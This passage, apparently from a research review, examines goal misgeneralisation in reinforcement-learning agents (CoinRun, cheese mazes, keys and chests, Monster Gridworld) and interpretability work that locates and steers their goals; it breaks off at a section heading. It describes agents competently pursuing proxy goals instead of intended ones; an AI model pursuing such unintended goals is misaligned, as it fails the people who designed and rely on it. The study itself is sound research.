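Hiding the coin hardly altered the score, but hiding an object that an agent does use can badly impair its play. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to one of their agents, the share of levels in which it died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 32.20 per cent. This was a different agent playing ordinary levels, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

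### A few coins out of place

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time, and tested each on levels where the position was always random. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end of the level. They published the rates only as a chart, from which one reader estimated that moving the coin 2 per cent of the time cut the goal failures to about a third.

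The incentive behind this change is tiny. Suppose an agent that only heads right misses about 41 per cent of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did. If 2 per cent of training levels have such a coin, heading right loses the agent 0.02 × 0.41 × 10, or about 0.08 of a possible 10 points per level. This is an overestimate, because some of those misses are deaths that an agent looking for the coin would also suffer. The 2021 agent ran for the end of the level because nothing in its training rewarded doing otherwise, and a loss of less than one per cent of the reward was enough to change that behaviour.

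The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common as goal failures fell, and suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent to do something more complicated than heading right without giving it enough practice to do it well. The way failures are counted could explain at least part of the rise more simply. An agent that leaves its usual route for a coin on an awkward ledge may die or get stuck there, which counts as a capability failure, while an agent that ignores the coin and safely reaches the end counts as a goal failure. The rise could therefore come from agents attempting something harder. Nobody has published a test that separates the two explanations.

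Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way in every training level, rather than anywhere in a few levels, and repeated the experiment with wider and wider ranges. Agents that trained with the coin always somewhere in the last fifth of the level collected it wherever it lay in the test. They had learned to go to the coin, although they could have learned to search near the end.

Both experiments suggest that the original agent's preference for the end of the level was weak and affected its behaviour only because nothing opposed it. That is encouraging, though less so for a designer whose training data very rarely include cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests regret-based training in that situation.

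### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues examined the network's critic and then its actor to determine whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right.

Because rewards were discounted for delay, a coin 200 steps away was worth about 8.2 points and one 20 steps away about 9.8. An accurate critic therefore had to raise its estimate as the character neared the end of the level. It could do this by detecting either the coin or the wall beside it, since the two always appeared together in training.

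The researchers initially tracked the critic's estimate through a single test level, which is weak evidence. The estimate may have risen slightly at the coin, and it rose much more when the end wall came into view. For the 2022 paper, they ran a larger comparison of the critic's estimates with and without a coin (n = 950), and the critic again assigned the highest value to the end wall.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show the parts of the screen that a network's output depends on. For each pixel, they calculated how much the critic's estimate would change if the pixel changed slightly, and they shaded the pixel accordingly. The end wall stood out in both training and test levels, while the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws stood out occasionally. Because the sign of the effect is hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), they relied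 only on its size. On this evidence, the wall affects the critic's estimate more than the coin does, but the coin may still have some effect.

The critic does not choose the agent's moves, so its value estimates alone do not establish that the agent's goal is to reach the wall. What the actor does at the wall is a separate question.

### A wall that does not stop the agent

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was the end wall or moving right by changing the wall so that the character could pass through it. If the goal were the wall, the agent should stop there or turn back after overshooting. Instead, it kept moving right in all 114 cases. If the cases were independent, it is unlikely that the agent would stop at the wall more than about 3 per cent of the time.

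This favours "move right" over "go to the wall" as a description of what the actor learned, and it is consistent with the agent continuing to jump against a solid wall with nothing to gain. The argument has a gap, though, because in training the level ended when the character touched the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stop at a place. An agent that aimed to touch the wall, as a successful player aims to touch the coin, would have achieved its aim on contact, and its behaviour afterwards would not be evidence of what it had learned. A harder test would place the wall off the agent's route, so that the agent had to turn left to reach it.

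The result also shows that the actor and critic are inconsistent with each other, even though they are two halves of one network. The critic's value estimate is highest at the wall, but the actor moves past it. Training did not rule this out, because a critic that detects the wall and an actor that moves right both perform well on the training levels, and neither was trained on the far side of the wall.

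For anyone who hopes to discover an agent's goal by looking inside it, this is a warning. The critic is the obvious place to look, because it is the part of the network that says how good a situation is. In CoinRun it would have given the wrong answer about where the agent was going to end up. (An agent that picked its moves by consulting the critic might well have stayed at the wall, but PPO does not build agents that way.)

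The permeable wall also strengthens the case for calling the CoinRun agent a device under Definition 2.1, one that follows a wrong habit rather than pursuing a wrong goal. The agent does more than the blind program, since it times its jumps and survives hazards in unfamiliar arrangements, but an agent could use these skills to follow a habit as well as to pursue a goal. CoinRun remains a clear case of an agent that keeps its capabilities without pursuing the intended goal, but it is rather weak evidence that a network acquired a different goal in any richer sense.

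### A network that seemed to value the coin

*Understanding RL Vision* appeared before the moved-coin experiment and gave a different impression of what such agents learn. Hilton and colleagues trained a network on the original CoinRun for about two billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then examined which objects on the screen raised or lowered the critic's estimate of success. One feature they found responded to coins and generally raised the estimate.

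Their method works on a layer in the middle of the network, where objects are easiest to recognise. Write A(x) for the activity of that layer when the network receives the screen x, and F for the rest of the calculation, so that the critic's estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is then

∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα ⊙ A(x),

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. In words, the method turns the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each part contributes to the estimate along the way. The contributions sum exactly to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the critic's estimate and what it would be if the layer were silent. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the contributions into a few features and named each one after the pieces of screen that excited it most.

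The contributions accurately break down the estimate, but they do not show what the network would do if the coin were elsewhere. Hilton and colleagues recognised this problem. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and in their example the estimate ought to rise by 2 per cent when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the wall, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Its estimates would be much the same either way. One of the mistakes they found suggests the same problem. The estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because of a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall.

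Koch and colleagues ran Hilton's published network on their own levels, in which they had moved the coin. Like theirs, it ran on to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident. A network can therefore have a recognisable coin detector that raises the critic's estimate and still run past coins.

The team then applied Hilton's tools to the new levels to see what had happened to the detector. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and no single feature represented it any more. Several features responded to parts of the screen that contained coins, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive and thought that how the network detected coins probably depended on their surroundings.

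Hilton agreed that there was "no doubt" about the behaviour, but he had reservations about the analysis. The first was that the test levels differed from the training levels more than the team had realised. His network had learned on the original CoinRun, which shows the character's speed with two grey squares in the corner of the screen, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which leaves the squares out. Their absence could matter for the coin in particular, because in *Understanding RL Vision* the feature that responded to coins also responded to one of the squares when the character was running right at full speed.

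His second reservation was that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the most important features and to measure their effect on the critic. If the old coin feature still had a weak effect, it could have dropped off the list while remaining in the network. Hilton proposed choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones. He also pointed out that pictures of what activates a feature most show only the extreme cases, so coins can appear in most of the pictures even when the feature gives them little weight.

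If the coin's effect on the critic really did shrink, the early layers may have failed to recognise a coin in an unusual place, or they may have recognised it and the later layers may have given it less weight. Hilton suspected a mixture of the two. The first would be partly a failure of perception, and so of capability, while the second is much closer to what people mean by a wrong goal. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained on slightly varied coin positions show that such a network can learn to recognise a coin anywhere, but not that the original agent had learned to.

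### Whether the agent could have fetched the coin

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test, meaning that a little tuning would bring the capability out. The closest test of this condition in CoinRun is an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, though they did not design it for that purpose. They were testing a proprietary method of their own company, Aligned AI, which makes their claims about the method hard to check, but the experiment is still useful for examining Shah and colleagues' condition.

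Their agent first explored 50 of the moved-coin levels without receiving any reward. From these observations, their algorithm constructed two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and the other for the right-hand end of the level. A person can then choose between the two by looking at a typical image for each. With the coin function selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that function instead of the game's reward. It then collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. In the level where the standard agent jumped endlessly against the wall, the retrained agent went back for the coin.

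The agent improved after 100,000 steps of retraining, one two-thousandth of the original 200 million, which suggests that it already had most of the skills it needed, as the definition of goal misgeneralisation requires. This is not a proper test, because nobody gave an untrained network the same 100,000 steps for comparison. The retrained agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report how many of those it missed because it died.

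Another of their levels shows that the two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. The standard agent stays on the left because monsters block its way to the right. The retrained agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can reach it. Under Koch and colleagues' method of counting, the standard agent's failure is a capability failure because it got stuck, but it got stuck only on the way to somewhere it did not need to go.

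A coin ahead of the agent and slightly off its path is a fairer test than the most striking example of the failure, in which the agent reaches the wall with the coin left behind. Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins never appear in the left half of the screen in ordinary play, because the character is always in the centre and the level ends when it reaches the coin from the left. An agent that has overshot a coin therefore sees something that never occurred in training, and it may fail to turn back for that reason as much as from any preference for the right. When the coin is ahead, the agent sees it on the usual side and still has time to change course.

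## Mazes: the cheese, the corner and the coloured objects

An agent can cross much of a CoinRun level by moving right and jumping, so it is hard to tell whether the agent is pursuing a goal or following a habit. Koch and colleagues also used Procgen's Maze game, in which no single direction leads through the maze and a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The game generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects squares at random without forming loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares. The standard game can put the cheese anywhere in the maze. During training, Koch and colleagues always put it in the upper right corner, and they then tested the agent on the standard game.

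The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. Unlike a CoinRun agent, which sees only part of its level, it saw the whole maze at every step, so the cheese was never out of view.

Koch and colleagues describe both this agent and the CoinRun agent as having learned a simple rule about which way to move. That description fits the maze agent less well, because the route to the upper right corner often leads left or down around a wall. For the same reason, the maze agent is a better candidate for an agent under Definition 2.1. However, its destination never changed in training, so the network might contain only a procedure for reaching that one place and nothing that could be used to reach another.

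*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilds the experiment as "Cheese in the Corner", using fixed-size mazes with a simpler layout of randomly placed blocks.

### Cheese near the corner

For the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the upper right. The region ranged from size 1, the corner itself, to size 16. The failure persisted even when the cheese was not always in the corner during training.

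This is stronger evidence than the original result. When the cheese is always in the corner, the triviality objection applies in full, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two goals. When the cheese's position varies, an agent that goes to the exact corner and stops there loses reward that it would have got by going to the cheese. Training then favours the intended goal, so the objection can't explain why an agent would still pass up the cheese for the corner. The result is also closer to what designers are likely to face, since a proxy that matches the reward perfectly should be rarer in practice than one that matches it fairly well.

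A mouse that heads for the upper right region and then looks for the cheese would earn nearly all the available reward. The larger region rules out "go to the corner" as a complete account of what training rewarded, but it does not rule out this two-part rule, which fails only when the cheese is outside that region. The experiment therefore shows that an imperfect proxy can survive as part of a more complicated rule, but not that an agent will keep following a proxy in situations where training has penalised it.

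Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents learned to collect the coin anywhere when its position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level. The maze agent trained on a region of size 5 did not always go to the cheese, even though that region covers a fifth of the width and height of the largest mazes (25 by 25 squares). This may be because a coin usually lies close to the agent's route, so fetching it takes only a small detour, whereas reaching cheese down another branch of a maze requires the mouse to turn away from the corner.

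In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) retested the trained networks, of which they count 15, for sizes 1 to 15. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares. The network for size 5, which they studied most closely, usually did. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the route to it diverged from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. Because the cheese was never on the way to the corner, few of these successes can be accidents like those common in CoinRun.

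The size-5 agent failed in 28.6 per cent of the mazes, and in some of those the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Small mazes may have helped the agent learn about the cheese. Some of the game's mazes are only three or five squares across and fit entirely inside a five-by-five region, so the cheese could be anywhere in them even during training.

### When the mouse turns towards the cheese

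Mini and colleagues then tested whether three distances in the maze could predict the mouse's choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance to the cheese from the "decision square", where the two routes part. A statistical model using these distances predicted the choice correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for guessing "cheese" every time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was longer.

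The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced the accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the other two factors lowered it by less than one percentage point. Its effect also had the same sign in all 13 networks that Mini and colleagues compared, for sizes 3 to 15. An earlier blog post on the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes one maze in which the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese, and another in which the cheese is further from the corner and the mouse does not make even a two-square detour.

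Mini and colleagues also concluded that the sight of nearby cheese triggers pursuit, because straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. An agent influenced only by how long it would take to reach the reward should respond only to the number of steps. The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance is much weaker than for the effect of steps, and the researchers were more cautious about it. Dropping straight-line distance lowered the accuracy by 0.7 points, and in four of the 13 networks its effect was zero or slightly reversed.

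They describe the network as pursuing "multiple context-dependent goals". The statistics are consistent with that, but a device without goals would be just as predictable if its moves depended on the same distances. They had to look inside the network to find out whether it contained anything like a goal.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters across all of it. About halfway through, its activity consists of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven that tracked the cheese's position. In channel 55, for example, the numbers were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the researchers moved the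 cheese.

A channel can track the cheese without influencing the mouse's moves. To test for influence, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity of the eleven channels with their activity from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore influence the choice mostly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

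A second measure gave a less clear result. Swapping the eleven channels changed the move probabilities, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 per cent when it was elsewhere. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The difference is in the expected direction but small, partly because the sensible move at most squares is the same wherever the cheese is.

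The study's best-known result is that changing a single number can redirect the mouse. When Mini and colleagues set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the route to the upper right corner and became less reliable further from it.

To measure how well it worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for each target square, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route:

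P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at step i, and t is the length of the route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all eleven channels edited. A mouse with a 0.647 probability of moving correctly at every step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong or wasted move only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it could waste a move and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

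### Seeing the cheese or wanting it

Mini and colleagues called these channels part of the circuits for a goal. A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only record where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that depends on where the cheese is, and that a motivation will always look unmotivated once it is broken down into mechanical steps.

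The reply is reasonable as a definition, but another of their experiments supports the reader's interpretation. They recorded the activity of the same layer with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The subtraction also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should have made the mouse keener, whereas if it meant "there is cheese here", adding it would have given the network no new information.

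Even on the reader's interpretation, the finding makes a failure of perception, which remained possible in CoinRun, much less plausible here. The eleven channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal, in mazes where it lies far outside its training region. The network detects the cheese and can walk to it, as it does in most mazes, so it comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralisation that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal.

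### Whether it wants the corner

The network's attraction to the corner was harder to locate. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by opening a path to a higher point at the upper right of a maze and recording how the network's activity changed. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so, which suggests that the vector did not capture all of the network's attraction to the corner.

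A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many of its channels had a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". Following these channels led to the cheese when it was in the top-right five-by-five squares, but often led to the top right even when the cheese was elsewhere. According to the post's discussion, some components add weight to the move towards the cheese and others to the move towards the corner, and the network takes the move with the larger total.

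Describing the size-5 network as simply seeking the corner is therefore too simple. The researchers had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and had treated mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. In the blog post, they called this a mistake and wrote that the agent's goals were richer than either or any combination of the two. They still thought it had some kind of goal at the top right. In mazes without cheese, it tends to go that way, though it often stops short of the corner.

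The original demonstration still stands. Its network had only seen cheese exactly in the corner, and the networks for sizes 1 and 2 behaved as Koch and colleagues had described. "It goes to the corner" remains a good prediction for them. Mini and colleagues did not look for the cause inside those two networks, so nobody knows whether they also track cheese that they never pursue.

The methods date from 2023, when the researchers picked out the eleven channels by eye. A later master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extends the work to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order before it reaches a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, and no object had its own channel. The same channels responded to all the objects, and their level of activity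 indicated which one the agent was pursuing.

In a test maze without locks, this agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made it go to the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. The thesis covers one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and its author warns that such edits may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses. Still, the results suggest that distinct channels like those for the cheese may occur only in a game with one thing to find, so a researcher trying to read an agent's goals from its activity could not count on finding each goal in its own channel.

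### A yellow gem or a red line

The cheese experiment tests whether the agent pursues an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which position gave no help, training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched its old target's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. Excluding the times it got stuck in a corner, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). In the 2021 version of the paper, the agent trained on a yellow gem, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and almost always took the star.

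With 102 trials, the 89 per cent figure is accurate to within about six percentage points, and an agent that picked objects at random would be very unlikely to come near it. In some of the remaining trials, the agent may have had no choice, because in a maze without loops one object sometimes blocks the only route to the other. The figure applies to only one trained agent, however.

The case study *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reproduced the preference for colour, but found that changing only the random seed used in training could turn it into a preference for shape. It traced the difference to how the agent detects its target. A screen image has separate red, green and blue channels, and nothing in training determines which of them the agent should use to find the yellow line.

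The objects' RGB values suggest how this could work. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, while pure red is full red alone. An agent that finds its target in the green channel would see the yellow gem clearly and could miss the red line altogether. An agent that relies on the red channel would see both objects equally well, so its choice would depend on something else, such as shape. The agent that takes the gem may therefore have no preference for colour over shape, because the red line is nearly invisible to it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of 108 maze agents, varies both features more systematically, with three colours and four shapes.

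### Whether an ambiguous target can produce a failure

It is not obvious that the agent did anything wrong by going to the gem. The original target is missing from the test with the gem and the line, so someone has to decide afterwards what the agent should have done. In the cheese experiment, the reward function already defines the correct behaviour. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, the same cheese is present in the test, and the standard game, which predates the experiment, already placed it at random.

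The training reward can be extended to the new objects in at least three ways. If it covers anything yellow, the agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time. If it covers any diagonal line, the agent mostly failed. If it covers only a yellow diagonal line, as it did in training, no agent could have earned a reward, because neither object qualifies. Definition 2.1 works badly under this third reading, because every competent agent would have low test reward and a recognisable goal, and so would count as a case of goal misgeneralisation whichever object it chose. Shah and colleagues' definition avoids that result, because no agent is capable of reaching an object that isn't there.

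In the 2021 version, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose the yellow star. Koch and colleagues wrote that this would be undesirable if the agent was meant to collect gems. They were right to make the verdict conditional, because the experiment does not demonstrate a failure by itself. An experimenter who waited to see which object the agent took could always declare that the other feature was the intended one, and any agent would then fail.

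A designer may want an agent to collect lines even if the training levels leave that goal ambiguous. For that designer, an agent that walks past a red line to reach a yellow gem has competently pursued the wrong goal. An ambiguous target can therefore produce a real failure, provided that someone fixed the intended goal before the test. The experiment itself measures an inductive bias, which depends on the random seed and so is not a stable property of the training method. A designer could not rely on this bias even if it happened to favour the right feature, and would do better to include lines of several colours in training.

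## Keys and shields: collecting what is no longer useful

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy accompanied the reward but did not help the agent earn it. Reaching the right-hand wall in CoinRun, for example, did nothing to earn the coin's 10 points. A proxy can also be a means to the reward, as keys are for an agent that earns points by opening chests. Training then reinforces collecting keys because they open chests, and the agent may keep collecting them where there is nothing left to open. Langosco and colleagues list this as a separate kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent pursues a means to the reward as a goal in itself.

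Matthew Barnett, who proposed the keys-and-chests game in September 2019, compared the problem to human appetite. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, so craving them helped people survive and reproduce. Calories are now plentiful in much of the world, but people still crave them, sometimes enough to harm their ability to reproduce. Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2010 finding by Singh and colleagues that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. That finding concerns rewards that a designer supplies, but it suggests why a learner might do well in training by valuing a means for its own sake.

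### Barnett's game and his test

In Barnett's design, the agent moves around a walled grid that contains keys and chests. It picks up keys by stepping onto them and can carry any number. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. Only opening a chest earns a reward. An agent without a key can walk over a chest, but this has no effect.

If a level has K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. An extra key raises this limit only when chests outnumber keys. Barnett wanted to train the agent with plenty of chests and few keys, so that every key it found would be useful. He expected it to learn to collect as many keys as possible and to run into a chest on the way to nearly every new key. He also suggested keeping the episodes short enough that the agent almost never ran out of keys.

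The test reverses the ratio of keys to chests and uses a much larger maze. If the agent finds its way around easily and gathers many keys but opens few or no chests, it has kept its skills but is using them to pursue the wrong goal.

Barnett thought comparing the trained agent with two hard-coded agents would make the evidence stronger. One would follow the best route for collecting keys and the other the best route for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, an observer could be confident that it had adopted the proxy.

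### A corridor with four keys and two chests

Collecting surplus keys can delay opening the chests. As an invented example, suppose the agent starts in a straight corridor with keys 5 and 10 squares to its right and chests 15 and 20 squares to its right. Two more keys lie 10 and 20 squares to its left. An agent that opens the chests as quickly as possible walks right, picks up two keys on the way, and opens the chests at steps 15 and 20. An agent that collects every key before opening any chest picks up the two on the right, then the two on the left by step 40, and walks back to open the chests at steps 75 and 80.

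Both agents open two chests. If each chest is worth 1 point and the reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value per step, as in Langosco and colleagues' training, their returns are

0.999¹⁵ + 0.999²⁰ ≈ 1.965 and 0.999⁷⁵ + 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 1.851.

Collecting the two useless keys takes 60 steps and reduces the agent's return by about 6 per cent. But if the episode ended after 60 steps, the chest-opening agent would still have both rewards, while the key collector would have four keys and no reward. How much surplus keys reduce the return therefore depends mostly on whether collecting them uses up time the agent needs for the chests.

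The example also shows a difficulty with Barnett's comparison. Both agents need the first two keys, so their first ten moves are identical, and a score averaged over the whole route would make them look more alike than they are. The eleventh move distinguishes them, because an agent with two keys and two chests ahead then either continues to the chests or turns back for more keys.

### What the trained agent did

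Koch and colleagues built the game in 2021 by adapting Procgen's Heist, and Langosco and colleagues kept it in the 2022 version. The adapted game drops Heist's gem and rewards the agent for each chest it opens. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent could use only half of the keys, but it routinely went out of its way to collect them all before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several random seeds.

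The paper's only measurement for this game is a chart of average return over training, in which the return is much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Pursuing keys would produce such a gap, but part of it could come from harder test levels and part from a missing skill. If the test levels simply swapped the numbers of keys and chests, a perfect agent could open equally many chests in both, but it would need longer in the test levels. In a training level it can take each key to the nearest chest and leave half the chests closed, while in a test level it has to reach every chest, however far away. The trained agent also had little practice at seeking out a distant chest, because there was usually one nearby during training.

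Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper compares the trained agent with Barnett's hard-coded agents. The best route for opening chests would show how much return the test levels offered, and the best route for collecting keys would show how closely the trained agent followed that route. The comparison need not be difficult, because a level with four keys and two chests has only 720 orders in which to visit all six objects, and a program can check every one. Langosco and colleagues also do not count the keys collected or the chests left closed, so the claim that the agent overvalues keys rests mainly on watching it play.

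*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* supplies some of what was missing. Its version of the game trains agents mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and tests them on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either. Agents with ordinary training did well on levels with surplus chests. On levels with surplus keys, they scored highly on the proxy goal and poorly on the real one, which is better evidence of retained skill than a low return alone. The study also trained other agents only on levels with surplus keys, and their results show what return is realistically achievable there. A separate program calculated the best achievable return for each level, which is in effect half of Barnett's comparison.

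A reader of Barnett's proposal predicted that an agent which could see the whole maze would easily discover the best policy, going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, and that this policy would work just as well with surplus keys. The reader expected failure to be more likely if the agent had a memory and saw only the five-by-five area around it. In the 2025 version, used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the agents saw the whole grid and had no memory, yet they still overvalued keys until about one training level in ten had a surplus of them. The failure therefore doesn't require a restricted view, though one might make it more common.

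### Why keys might become the goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting them is a less sparse objective than opening chests, meaning that the agent makes progress towards it more often. The objective is less sparse only to a limited extent. Opening a chest uses up a key, so the number of keys collected always equals the number of chests opened plus the number of keys the agent is carrying. The agent collects keys before it opens chests, but in a training level where it spends nearly all its keys, it doesn't collect them much more often than it opens chests.

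The timing could still matter because of the critic. On the training levels, an accurate critic raises its estimate of future reward as soon as the agent picks up a key, since a key nearly always leads to a chest. PPO counts this rise as well as the reward itself when it estimates how good an action was, so picking up a key can be reinforced before any chest opens. To stay accurate in the test, the critic would have to stop raising its estimate for new keys once the agent had enough for the remaining chests, which the training levels never required. This is a conjecture, because Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun.

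### All the keys, then all the chests

A reader of the 2021 results proposed instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. If so, opening chests is still part of the agent's goal, but it pursues that goal in a wasteful order. The all-keys agent in the corridor behaves this way and opens both chests if it has time. Definition 2.1 requires low reward in the test, so an agent that reliably opened every chest would not be a case of goal misgeneralisation, even if it first collected many keys it didn't need.

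The published descriptions leave it unclear whether the agent eventually opens every chest. Collecting every key "before opening the last chest" suggests that it does, while "sometimes visiting chests" suggests that chests matter less. The low return is some evidence that it does not open them all. If the chart shows undiscounted reward, a delay cannot lower it, so the agent must have left some chests closed. It may have been indifferent to them, run out of time, or got stuck.

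The number of chests the agent did open is also ambiguous, because it may have opened some by accident. Heist's mazes come from the same algorithm as the cheese mazes and have no loops, so a chest in a corridor may lie on the only route to a key. An agent that carries a key opens such a chest just by walking past. An experimenter would need a baseline for these accidents, like the one the invisible coin provides in CoinRun.

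A better test would start the agent with several keys in its inventory, no keys in the maze and one chest far away. If the agent follows the rule "all the keys, then all the chests", it should go straight to the chest. If it pursues only keys, it should reach the chest no sooner than an agent that cannot see the chest. The game also shows the agent the keys it is carrying, which complicates even this test.

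### The keys in the inventory

The game displays the agent's inventory of keys in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures of keys and never opened the remaining chests.

Koch and colleagues treated getting stuck in CoinRun as a capability failure. The inventory episodes count as capability failures by the same rule, since the agent is trying to collect keys that it already has and cannot reach. Training may not have corrected this mistake because an agent surrounded by chests soon spends its keys, so the inventory display would seldom show several for long. Chests are scarce in the test, so the display would often show a row of unused keys.

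The mistake is still evidence about the agent's goal. An agent that pursued only chests and already had enough keys would have headed for a chest, even if it could not tell a picture of a key from a real one. The trained agent headed for the pictures, which suggests that it was attracted to keys whether or not it needed them. A simple reflex to move towards anything that looks like a key would have the same effect, so these episodes do not show that the agent was pursuing a goal in any richer sense. They would be best counted separately from the episodes in which the agent collected real keys it did not need, but Langosco and colleagues do not report how many there were of either.

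### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues ran a similar experiment with better measurements. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. Shields are worth no points, but if the agent is carrying one when it meets a monster, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20 per cent chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot simply outrun them. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

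The main agent trained on episodes of 25 steps. Shah and colleagues tested it on episodes of 200 steps and compared it with agents trained on episodes of 100 and 200 steps, and with one that moved at random. They trained ten agents for each episode length, for at least three billion steps each, by which time performance had stopped improving. They discarded the best and worst of each ten and ran the remaining eight on 100 test episodes each. Discarding the extremes prevents one odd agent from distorting the average but also hides some of the variation between training runs.

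Over the longer episodes, the 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents were almost indistinguishable from the 200-step agents. Once the monsters had gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents picked up shields at about the same rate as the random agent, as expected if they only walked over them by chance. The 25-step agents picked up shields at a higher rate, which chance contact does not explain.

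Shah and colleagues let the agent run for longer, without moving a coin or changing the ratio of objects. The agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying all the monsters. An agent that was worse at fighting would have stayed in familiar conditions for longer. The experiment is less contrived than CoinRun, because a designer might well train a system on short episodes to save time and then leave it running.

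### Between always and only when needed

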